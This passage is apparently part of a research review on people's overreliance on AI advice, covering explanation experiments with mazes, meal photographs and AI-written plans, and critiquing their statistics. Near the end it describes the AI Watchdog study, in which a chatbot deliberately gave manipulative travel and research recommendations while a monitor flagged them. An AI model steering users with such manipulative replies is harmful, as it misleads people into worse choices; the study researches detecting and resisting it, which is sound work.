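Yet the researchers had designed the misleading apartments by studying the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The detail that hindered people pricing one apartment after another helped the researchers find a weakness in the model, so the same display may not suit both debugging and everyday use.

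Several features of these experiments limit what they show about overreliance. Participants gave a price rather than accepting or rejecting the model's answer, so the experiments measure how far people moved away from a bad prediction, not the share of wrong outputs they accepted. The main test apartment was invented and had no true price. Participants received a flat fee, which gave them less reason to take care than Bansal and colleagues' bonuses did. The evidence on serious errors comes from a few apartments, all with too many bathrooms.

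Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest keeping a model's internals hidden until the user asks for them. None of their experiments tested that arrangement.

### How typical these results are

Two teams of researchers could have picked unusually unhelpful explanations, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a broader check. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which gave 370 comparisons.

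They combined results from different tasks using Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), although there were signs that journals had published favourable comparisons of this kind more readily. On average, the experiments did not find complementary performance, because people with AI help did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

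Explanations made little difference:

| | Comparisons | Against the better of person and AI | Against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |

The difference between the rows was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how a task is divided between person and AI. The small difference agrees with Bansal and colleagues' findings on accuracy, but it is not independent support because their experiments are among the 106 analyzed.

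The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is weaker evidence about overreliance, because it measured overall performance. It also recorded only whether an explanation was present. A highlighted word in a beer review and a route drawn through a maze would count as the same treatment, even though the highlighted word barely helps a person check the answer and the route can make an error obvious. If some explanations help and others do harm, the average effect could be close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. The results varied far more than chance would produce, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

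Performance did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's score. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

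One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. A bird-watcher can check a bird label at a glance, but someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has no easy way to check the AI's answer, with or without an explanation. The AI outperformed people in 249 of the 370 comparisons.

The AI systems in the analysis were also mostly different from current ones. Deep-learning models, a broad class that includes RoBERTa, accounted for 198 comparisons. Another 65 used simulated AI whose answers the researchers controlled, and the rest used simpler statistical models. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and the literature search ended before most research on chatbots had appeared.

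Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, look more directly at overreliance. "Automation bias" is an older name for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They reviewed 35 experimental studies, published in journals between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven were about healthcare. The most common measure was how often people agreed with incorrect AI advice, which is close to overreliance as defined here. The review left out conference papers, including those by Bansal and colleagues and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, so we can use it to check whether similar results turn up elsewhere.

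In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists read mammograms with an AI, and some saw heat maps marking the areas behind its suggestions. The heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest of the image. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly.

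Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave 41 participants AI recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions with four kinds of explanation, including examples of similar cases and descriptions of what would have changed the AI's answer. None of the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to spot a wrong recommendation.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make an AI more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. But they also include Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions. In three other studies, researchers found little sign of a general deference to AI and attributed people's agreement with it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour advice that matches what a person already thinks.

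The review describes its studies one by one and doesn't calculate an average effect, so readers can't tell from it how large the problem is or how often explanations make it worse. Its total of 19,774 participants is less impressive than it looks, since 9,000 came from one study of aeroplane identification. The search terms included "automation bias", "over-reliance" and "cognitive bias", which would favour studies that set out to find a problem. The AI systems ranged from programs that detect aneurysms in brain scans to a supposed AI teammate that was really a person.

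The evidence also cannot separate the length of an explanation from its usefulness. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians choosing antidepressants were most vulnerable to wrong advice when the explanations were very simple. Cecil and colleagues (2024), with 1,403 participants in a hiring task, found that complex explanations added to people's mental load and were hard to process. Both kinds of explanation can make an error hard to find, though Romeo and Conti treat the findings as a tension between simplicity and detail.

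A hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) comes closer to measuring checking itself. Its 93 participants chose job candidates using an AI dashboard, and those who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes increased their checking, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. People checked less when the dashboard combined everything into one matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not significantly worse.

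## The maze experiments: changing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much work it took to check the AI's answer, whereas the studies in the previous section mostly compared people who had an explanation with people who didn't. They used mazes with four exits because they could make the mazes harder without requiring expert knowledge, and could make the explanations easier or harder to follow.

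Easy mazes were 10×10 grids, medium mazes 25×25 and hard mazes 50×50. Before the experiments, six workers on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, tried the mazes without an AI. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six got it right, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one worker got it wrong.

The simulated AI was normally wrong in 20% of its suggestions. The researchers spread these errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants wouldn't associate them with one kind of maze. In the first four studies, participants solved a few mazes alone, practised with the AI and then began the test. During practice they learned whether their answers were right, but during the test they didn't. Participants usually received $4 for 20 minutes.

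The five studies had 731 participants in total. The sample sizes for the separate studies add up to 1,156, because the second and third studies reused groups from earlier ones:

| Study | What the researchers varied | New participants | Reused participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze; suggestion alone or with a drawn route | 340 | 0 |
| 2 | Drawn or written route | 170 | 170 |
| 3 | How obvious the route made an error | 31 | 255 |
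| 4 | Bonus for a right answer; suggestion alone or with a drawn route | 114 | 0 |
| 5 | Pay for working with an explanation | 76 | 0 |

The first three studies are therefore not independent. If the people who saw drawn routes in the first study happened to be unusually careful, they would have made drawn routes look better in all three.

### Easy, medium and hard mazes

In the first study, half of the participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, and the other half also saw its route as a line on the maze. In each half, some people did 30 easy and medium mazes, while the others did only 15 hard ones because those took longer. Each person in the hard condition saw only three wrong suggestions.

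| Comparison of overreliance | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium minus easy mazes, suggestion alone | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Suggestion alone minus drawn route, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion alone minus drawn route, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion alone minus drawn route, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

These differences are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. They are probably log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes such as accepting a suggestion. If so, the estimate for hard mazes means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the route as with it. For example, if people accepted 60% of wrong suggestions without the route, they would accept about 21% with it, and if they accepted 30% without it, they would accept about 7% with it.

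Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that drawn routes would reduce overreliance in medium and hard mazes but not in easy ones. The prediction for medium mazes failed, and they suggest those mazes weren't hard enough for the route to save much effort. In hard mazes, the routes also made people more accurate overall, though this analysis wasn't planned.

The results support the claim about difficulty less strongly than they first appear to. The estimate for medium mazes is in the predicted direction, and its interval overlaps considerably with the one for hard mazes. None of the hypotheses directly addressed whether the reduction was larger in one kind of maze than in another. The effect could be about the same size in hard and medium mazes, even though it is clear only in the hard ones.

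The paper treats the easy-maze result as confirming its prediction of no difference, which seems generous. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in hard mazes. Easy mazes also had little overreliance to reduce. On the log-odds reading, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 53 times lower in easy mazes than in medium ones. Even if people had accepted half of the wrong suggestions in medium mazes, they would have accepted only about 2% in easy ones.

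### The same route, easier or harder to read

In the second study, 170 new participants got the AI's route as written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with the people who had seen drawn routes in the first study. Overreliance was lower with drawn routes than with written ones, by an estimated 1.63 in both medium mazes (0.56 to 2.78) and hard ones (0.69 to 2.57). Written routes had no detectable effect on overreliance compared with the suggestion alone.

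This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether detail itself helps, because both groups had the AI's complete route and only the effort of following it differed. However, participants were not randomly assigned to a format. Everyone with written routes joined later, so any difference between the two waves of recruits would look like an effect of the format.

The third study used hard mazes to test whether some overreliance would remain however obvious the error was. Sixteen people saw the line that stops at a wall, and 15 saw the line that turns blue beyond the wall. The comparison groups were 85 people from each of the earlier hard-maze conditions: suggestion alone, drawn route and written route.

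People who saw the line that stopped accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion (a difference of 3.34, interval 1.31 to 5.36). They also did better than people with written routes. The comparison with the ordinary drawn line was inconclusive (a difference of 1.48, interval −0.49 to 3.60). Nobody who saw the line that turned blue accepted a wrong suggestion.

That 0% needs a lot of caution because it comes from only 45 decisions that could count as overreliance, three from each of 15 people. If 18% of all users would sometimes accept a wrong suggestion with this display, a random group of 15 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The model's estimates for the blue line are around 40, with intervals that reach past 150, because a group with no errors provides almost no information about the size of the difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe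 the study as exploratory and say it needs more participants.

The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, so participants could reject a suggestion because of its colour, without looking at the walls. A real system that could detect such an error might as well withhold the answer or search for another route. The result is evidence against the idea that people defer to an AI whatever they see, but it is weak evidence about how people behave when they have to find the error themselves.

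### Bonuses, and the price of an explanation

The fourth study tested whether people rely on the AI less when a right answer is worth more. Each of the 114 new participants earned 1 cent for every hard maze they answered correctly in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Each half had eight mazes, so the better-paid half was worth up to $4, as much as the usual payment for taking part.

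The larger bonus reduced overreliance by an estimated 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). Half of the participants were given a drawn route, which reduced it by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). If these are log-odds, a bonus 50 times as large reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, while a drawn route reduced them by a factor of about 12. This fits Enke and colleagues' finding that people gain little from trying harder if they can't see where the mistake is.

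The bonus may have a smaller effect in other settings. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave each person both bonuses because people judge a payment against a reference point. One cent probably seems worse to someone who has just been earning 50 cents, and that person may stop trying. People who had only been offered one cent might have been more careful.

The result for drawn routes matters more because it replicates the first study's main finding with new participants. This is the best evidence in the series that the finding was not a fluke of one sample.

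The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. It adapted cognitive effort discounting, a method that Andrew Westbrook and others introduced in 2013. People choose between a harder task for a fixed payment and an easier one for less, and the researchers adjust the lower payment until the two options seem equally attractive.

Here, the harder option paid 100 credits for a maze without an explanation. The easier option included an explanation and at first paid 50 credits. Its pay was supposed to rise each time a participant chose the harder option and fall each time they chose the easier one. After five choices, the difference between 100 credits and the easier option's final pay was the value the participant placed on the explanation. For example, someone who ended at 70 credits valued it at 30.

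Thirty-eight people gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones (5 to 29). In medium mazes, another 38 people gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for a written one (10 to 28). Those 19 credits were worth about two cents.

These results fit the framework, but the measurement has problems. The paper's formula does not match the search described in the text. If someone chose the explanation twice in a row, the pay for that option would fall from 50 credits to 25 and then rise to 37.5, when it should have fallen again. This may only be a misprint, but if the experiment used that formula, it could not have recorded a value above about 67 credits, even for someone who always chose the explanation. The paper also describes the 100-credit option in two ways, as working alone and as working with the AI's suggestion but no explanation. If it meant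 working alone, the measured value of the explanation would include the value of the suggestion.

The study also left out hard mazes, the only ones in which drawn routes had clearly reduced overreliance compared with the suggestion alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues presume that the results would extend to hard mazes. The choices also don't show whether people pay for an explanation because it helps them check the answer or because it makes accepting the answer more comfortable.

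### An error that was always there to find

The AI's wrong routes always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the whole line could find the error with certainty. Most explanations, such as the highlights in the book reviews Bansal and colleagues used, contain no such definite sign of an error.

The maze experiments mainly reduced the effort of checking in cases where a careful check was already almost certain to find the error. People caught more errors when a reliable check took less effort. The experiments don't show what happens when an explanation is quick to read but gives no sign of the error.

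Participants also practiced spotting the AI's errors before the test. In the easy and medium condition, the AI was wrong in two of the ten practice mazes, and people found out immediately whether they had answered correctly. Those with drawn routes could therefore learn what a bad route looked like. Vasconcelos and colleagues added the practice because people in pilot tests had behaved erratically before they got used to the AI. People who start using a chatbot or an agent at work rarely get this kind of practice.

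Vasconcelos and colleagues chose "perfect" explanations so that differences in quality would not affect the results. They expect lower-quality explanations to affect overreliance in much the same way as explanations that are hard to understand, though they did not test this. That may be too optimistic. Written routes left people about as likely to accept a wrong answer as they were with no explanation, but the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiments suggest that a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can make people more likely to accept it than if they had no explanation.

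The experiments also did not include unfaithful explanations. Fok and Weld's argument implies that these would do little harm in a maze, but they matter more when an explanation is a claim about what the AI did. If an agent reports that it took a price from the official website, the user can't confirm this from the report alone.

### Stakes, open-ended work and a task that failed

A participant loses very little by choosing a wrong exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect higher stakes to discourage overreliance in general, but warn that people value gains and losses differently, so the results may not carry over to decisions such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend. In the Stanford HAI article, Helena Vasconcelos describes bonuses as a stand-in for other benefits, such as a more satisfying task.

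When the stakes are high, checking an AI's output often takes a lot of time or effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and others in which clinicians had no time to study an AI's explanation for each patient and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence would help them estimate how often the AI is wrong, but would not make an error in a particular patient's case easier to find.

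Open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or a plan, may have no single right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave this problem to future research. The framework may still apply to the parts that someone can check, such as the quotations in an essay, but not to the quality of the essay as a whole.

In pilot tests of the maze task, the results changed when the researchers added a progress bar, gave the AI a name, told participants how accurate it was or changed the number of questions. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check the AI's answers. The effects may go in the same direction in other settings, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same size.

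Before the maze experiments, the team preregistered two studies with another task, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia text, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. Some saw the sentence or phrase behind the AI's answer highlighted. The effects did not appear to be large, so the researchers stopped with far fewer participants than planned and did not publish the numbers.

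Vasconcelos and colleagues think that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. Some participants' comments support this. In the hard version without highlights, at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The researchers had also expected explanations to add effort to an easy task, but later concluded that this was wrong and that explanations simply don't reduce the effort.

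The researchers deserve credit for describing these studies, but the failed task shows how easily the framework can accommodate a disappointing result. They say that the Wikipedia task was too easy, that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough, and that in Bansal and colleagues' study the reviews could have been too easy and the arguments about law questions too complicated. Each explanation is plausible, but all of them came after the results. A stricter test would first measure how long people take to do a task alone and how long they take to check an explanation, then use the difference to predict how much overreliance will fall. The maze studies varied effort by design, but the measures the paper lists don't include the time people spent checking.

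### Later tests of the idea

No other team appears to have published a replication of the maze experiments. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), a workshop paper on a 340-person maze experiment, is an earlier version of the same work rather than a replication.

Later papers sometimes state the result more firmly than the evidence allows. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across the five studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. But the fifth study did not measure overreliance, and the evidence for "only" comes partly from the inconclusive comparisons in easy and medium mazes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) is more cautious. It accepts that the cost-benefit account can explain why explanations sometimes fail, but argues that limitations prevent it from generalising to other kinds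 of work with AI.

The closest extension is *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with either no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it further. The path task resembles the mazes but the language task does not, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to finding routes in a picture.

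A German experiment by a different team from the one behind HANSEL found almost the reverse of the maze pattern. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read a short biography and identify the person's profession as teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All participants saw suggestions from a simple AI, and 97 of them also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against its answer.

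To find out how the highlights worked on easy and hard decisions, the researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if the answers were evenly spread over all five. If 60% of people chose the most popular answer, it scored 0.5. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong scored from 0.10 to 0.66.

On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people without them. As the decisions got harder, overreliance rose in both groups, but it rose faster with highlights (p = .039 for the difference between the two increases). On the hardest biographies, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong suggestions, though this may be chance.

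Zhang and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a lot of work, but persistence leads to a clear answer. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one profession seems plausible. Showing the route through a large maze therefore saves the reader a long search, while highlighting a word in an ambiguous biography doesn't settle which profession is right.

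This suggests that an explanation has to remove the particular difficulty the user faces, so designers shouldn't add explanations wherever a task is hard. The highlights also helped with easy biographies, which is a problem for the claim that explanations don't help with easy tasks. The results may differ because the AI misled people even on the easiest biographies, so there was some overreliance for the highlights to reduce, while there was probably very little in the easy mazes.

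The biography result is fairly tentative. It depends on 14 texts that the researchers selected, and the corresponding pattern in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = .118). The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each group with decisions made without AI. In that analysis, the increase in overreliance did not differ significantly between people who saw highlights and people who did not.

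The results of *Graphionale* (2026), an experiment with a language model, are closer to the maze pattern. Diagrams of the model's arguments had an advantage only on hard questions. In verbal reasoning, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers only among people with a high need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with a high need for cognition also benefited more from the explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*.

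The maze experiments had suggested the opposite. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear link with need for cognition in hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis of medium mazes, drawn routes made less difference to people who scored high on it. These findings may differ because following a line takes so little effort that even people who dislike thinking hard will do it, while a diagram of an argument still takes thought. If so, the users most likely to skip checking would gain least from an explanation that takes effort to use. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same people both kinds of explanation.

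Other recent studies show that a more visual or detailed display isn't enough to reduce overreliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers made decisions about teaching, and highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on overreliance. With only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the items that the AI got wrong, and crowdworkers on 76%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. A richer display made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. They followed 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8% with a sparser display, and 64.6% of the wrong advice, compared with 56.2%.

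All of these experiments are short, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say that reliance might change with longer use. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) explores this with a computer simulation of people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. Those who verify learn how well the AI did. Those who accept without checking learn less, tend to overestimate the AI's performance and influence their neighbours to stop checking. A group could then drift into overreliance even if the effort of each check never changed. The modellers built these tendencies into the simulation, so it can show where they might lead but not whether real users have them.

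## Experiments that make people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions change what a person does before accepting an answer. They mostly leave the explanation alone, whereas the maze experiments changed it to make checking easier. The idea comes from medicine, where many misdiagnoses result from biased thinking rather than a lack of knowledge. Doctors may have to work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such measures improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does.

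### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. They chose both from lists of about ten, so a guesser would pick the right ingredient to replace 10% of the time and the best complete swap 1% of the time.

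| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation, immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
| Own answer first | The suggestion and explanation after an initial answer, which they could then change |
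| Wait | The suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |

The last three are the forcing functions, and earlier research had given some reason to expect each to work. People had made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an AI's advice, a slower algorithm had improved accuracy, and unrequested advice can provoke resistance. The on-demand design hid both the AI's answer and its reasons, whereas a collapsed display of an agent's steps usually leaves the answer in view.

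The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrates each would save and how similar it would taste. The AI was simulated, and all its errors came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. If it missed the rice on a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, for example, it would suggest replacing the chicken or the carrots, and the figures for the replacements would look reasonable. To find the error, a participant had to notice that rice was missing from the list of ingredients.

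Each participant worked under two conditions and answered 12 scored questions in each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two ordinary designs as a group with the three forcing functions as a group. These are the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
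| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing functions substantially reduced overreliance, from 64% to 48% (p = .003), but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Seeing the AI's wrong suggestion and explanation immediately cut the share of correct answers from 49% to 8%, and the forcing functions recovered less than half of that loss.

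Results for the complete swap were weaker. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions found the best swap 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the ordinary designs and 18% for people without AI. Overreliance was 26% with forcing functions and 30% with the ordinary designs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The claim that forcing functions reduced overreliance therefore depends on the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

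The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so designers can't use the experiment to choose among them. They may have worked for different reasons. Someone who answers first has already looked for the main source of carbohydrates, and can check the AI's suggestion almost instantly by comparing the two answers. A 30-second wait gives people time to look for it themselves but doesn't require them to.

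Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This was reasonable, since those people got nothing right, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about whether forcing functions help people who are barely trying.

### Why the scores stayed the same

The forcing functions helped people catch errors but did not make them more accurate overall, probably because people also relied less on the AI's correct suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that loss directly, but the averages allow a rough estimate.

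The AI was right on nine of the 12 questions. People with the ordinary designs averaged 56% overall but only 8% on the three questions the AI got wrong, so they must have found the right ingredient on about 72% of the other nine. The same calculation gives about 67% for people with forcing functions. Over the 12 questions, the average person with forcing functions got about 0.6 more answers right where the AI was wrong and almost 0.5 fewer where it was right. The five-point loss is calculated from rounded averages and could be partly due to chance.

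If it is real, the value of a forcing function depends on how often the AI is wrong. With a gain of 19 points on wrong suggestions and a loss of five on right ones, accuracy would improve only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time:

| AI's error rate | Effect of forcing functions on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 4 points lower |
| 25%, as in the experiment | About 1 point higher |
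| 40% | About 5 points higher |

This assumes that people would respond the same way if the AI's accuracy were different, which they might not. It also counts a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad.

The AI was also much better at this task than the participants. People without it found the right ingredient 42% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time, so always following it would have beaten every group's accuracy. A forcing function may improve overall accuracy more when people and the AI are about equally accurate, because people who reject the AI's advice are then more likely to choose a right answer instead.

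### Trust, liking and need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. On five-point scales, trust in the AI averaged 3.72 with forcing functions against 3.91 with the ordinary designs, and agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently" averaged 3.62 against 3.78. Neither difference was significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they didn't find the task harder.

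The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted the AI less, or were less keen to use it, did better on the questions it got wrong. An annoying design could produce that pattern by making people both more careful and less happy, but people who notice that the AI has missed the rice will probably trust it less whatever the design, and sceptical people may check more to begin with. Lower trust is not necessarily a problem when an AI is wrong a quarter of the time, but a company whose users switch the feature off won't benefit from it.

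The researchers then split participants at the median score on a four-question measure of need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. They worried that forcing functions would mainly help people who already do well on demanding tasks.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: ordinary → forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
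| Found the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Found the best complete swap | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

The fall in overreliance and the improvement in complete swaps were significant only in the high group. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions helped this group more. Yet both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points in one and 17 in the other. A significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially when each contains only about half of the participants.

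People who enjoy thinking (those with a high need for cognition) overrelied more, probably because the others made more mistakes of their own. When the AI was wrong, people with a low need for cognition chose a wrong ingredient other than the one it suggested almost 40% of the time, compared with about 15% in the high group. With ten options, a careless answer usually counts as an ordinary mistake rather than overreliance, so a low overreliance rate doesn't always mean that someone is checking well.

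The drop in trust and liking also came from the high group. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing functions, while the low group's stayed at 3.93. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking might therefore benefit from stricter forcing functions and still accept them. They also propose using forcing functions only in the few cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision. That would reduce annoyance, but the system would have to predict fairly well when it was likely to be wrong.

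### Showing only part of an explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation. Sander de Jong and three colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. The hope is that people will have to work out the rest, and may find the mistake while doing so. They can read a complete explanation passively, or skip it because it looks thorough.

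In the experiments on shortest paths and text correction, however, partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones did.

This result fits the cost-benefit account well. Suppose checking a suggested path takes 60 seconds with no explanation, 35 seconds with half of one and 10 seconds with a full one. More people will check as the time falls, which would produce the order seen in the experiments. If the main benefit had come from making people work out the missing part, partial explanations should have done better than full ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect that only if the full explanation were harder to use.

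Partial explanations may still have made people think more, but comparing them with no explanation can't show this, because people with a partial explanation also had more information. A better test would give two groups the same full explanation in the end, but one group would first get a partial explanation and have to complete it. Any difference between the groups then couldn't be due to one having more information.

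Partial explanations could also lead people to check more because there is less to read, as long as the decisive clue is still there. That would fit the cost-benefit account without any forcing effect. On a short grammar exercise, even a full explanation is probably quick to read, so the results don't show whether partial explanations would have an advantage on much longer work, such as a 40-step agent task.

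### Forcing functions for plans and chatbots

Newer studies test forcing functions with language models, whose output is often much longer than a suggested ingredient. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied these functions to the plans that AI systems often show before carrying out a request. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

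Some participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Others chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers counted a case as overreliance if the participant wrote feedback accepting a plan or draft that contained an error.

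Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question. The difference was significant (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than these comparisons support. The test also appears to have treated each person's three judgements of faulty plans as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

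A second analysis of feedback accuracy on all five tasks, which allowed for repeated answers and differences between people, contradicts the simple averages. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the simple averages but the least accurate in the second analysis, with less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The order of all four groups was exactly reversed, and so was the difference between tasks with and without errors. One possible explanation is that the researchers accidentally coded inaccurate answers as accurate ones in the model. If so, the result would favour the assumptions question over the control. As published, it favours the control, so the study is weak evidence for either conclusion.

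Even if the assumptions question helped, it may have done so by giving participants information. They could choose from possible assumptions that a language model had written for each step, whereas the what-if question used a standard template. Reading that a step assumes access to certain data makes it easier to notice that the data isn't there. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one participant had skimmed the draft and didn't know where to start. After answering the assumptions question, they realised that the AI was relying on information missing from the source document.

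The interviews also suggest that forcing functions can direct people to evidence they would otherwise ignore. With both questions, participants often went back to the source document, including some who had barely looked at it before. In the main experiment, however, people rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, even though the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

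The control group was also pushed to think to some extent. Everyone answered a question about the plan and rated how ready the work was before reaching the forcing function, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. An ordinary user who can copy a draft straight into an email has less reason to examine it, so a forcing function might make more difference for that user.

*AI Watchdog* tested a forcing function during longer conversations. Its 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot gave manipulative replies at ten points in the two conversations. In one, it described a hotel in glowing terms and a cheaper, higher-rated one in a single plain sentence. Participants could check the prices and ratings through links to Google.

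A separate program monitored the conversation, and when it detected manipulation, an animated dog barked. One group could dismiss the warning, while another had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups got a briefing beforehand, one with a writing exercise and one without, and a control group got no help.

People in the control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. The simple warning cut this to 53.7%. The group that had to write a reply and the groups with a briefing did not differ significantly from the control group. The researchers had predicted that the warning with a written reply would work best.

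The simple warning marked a suspicious message when it mattered, much like the red message about odd apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments. Writing a reply took more effort but gave people no further clue about what was wrong. The detector also raised many false alarms, so people sometimes had to write about messages that contained no manipulation. They may have come to treat the writing as a formality, though the experiment didn't measure this.

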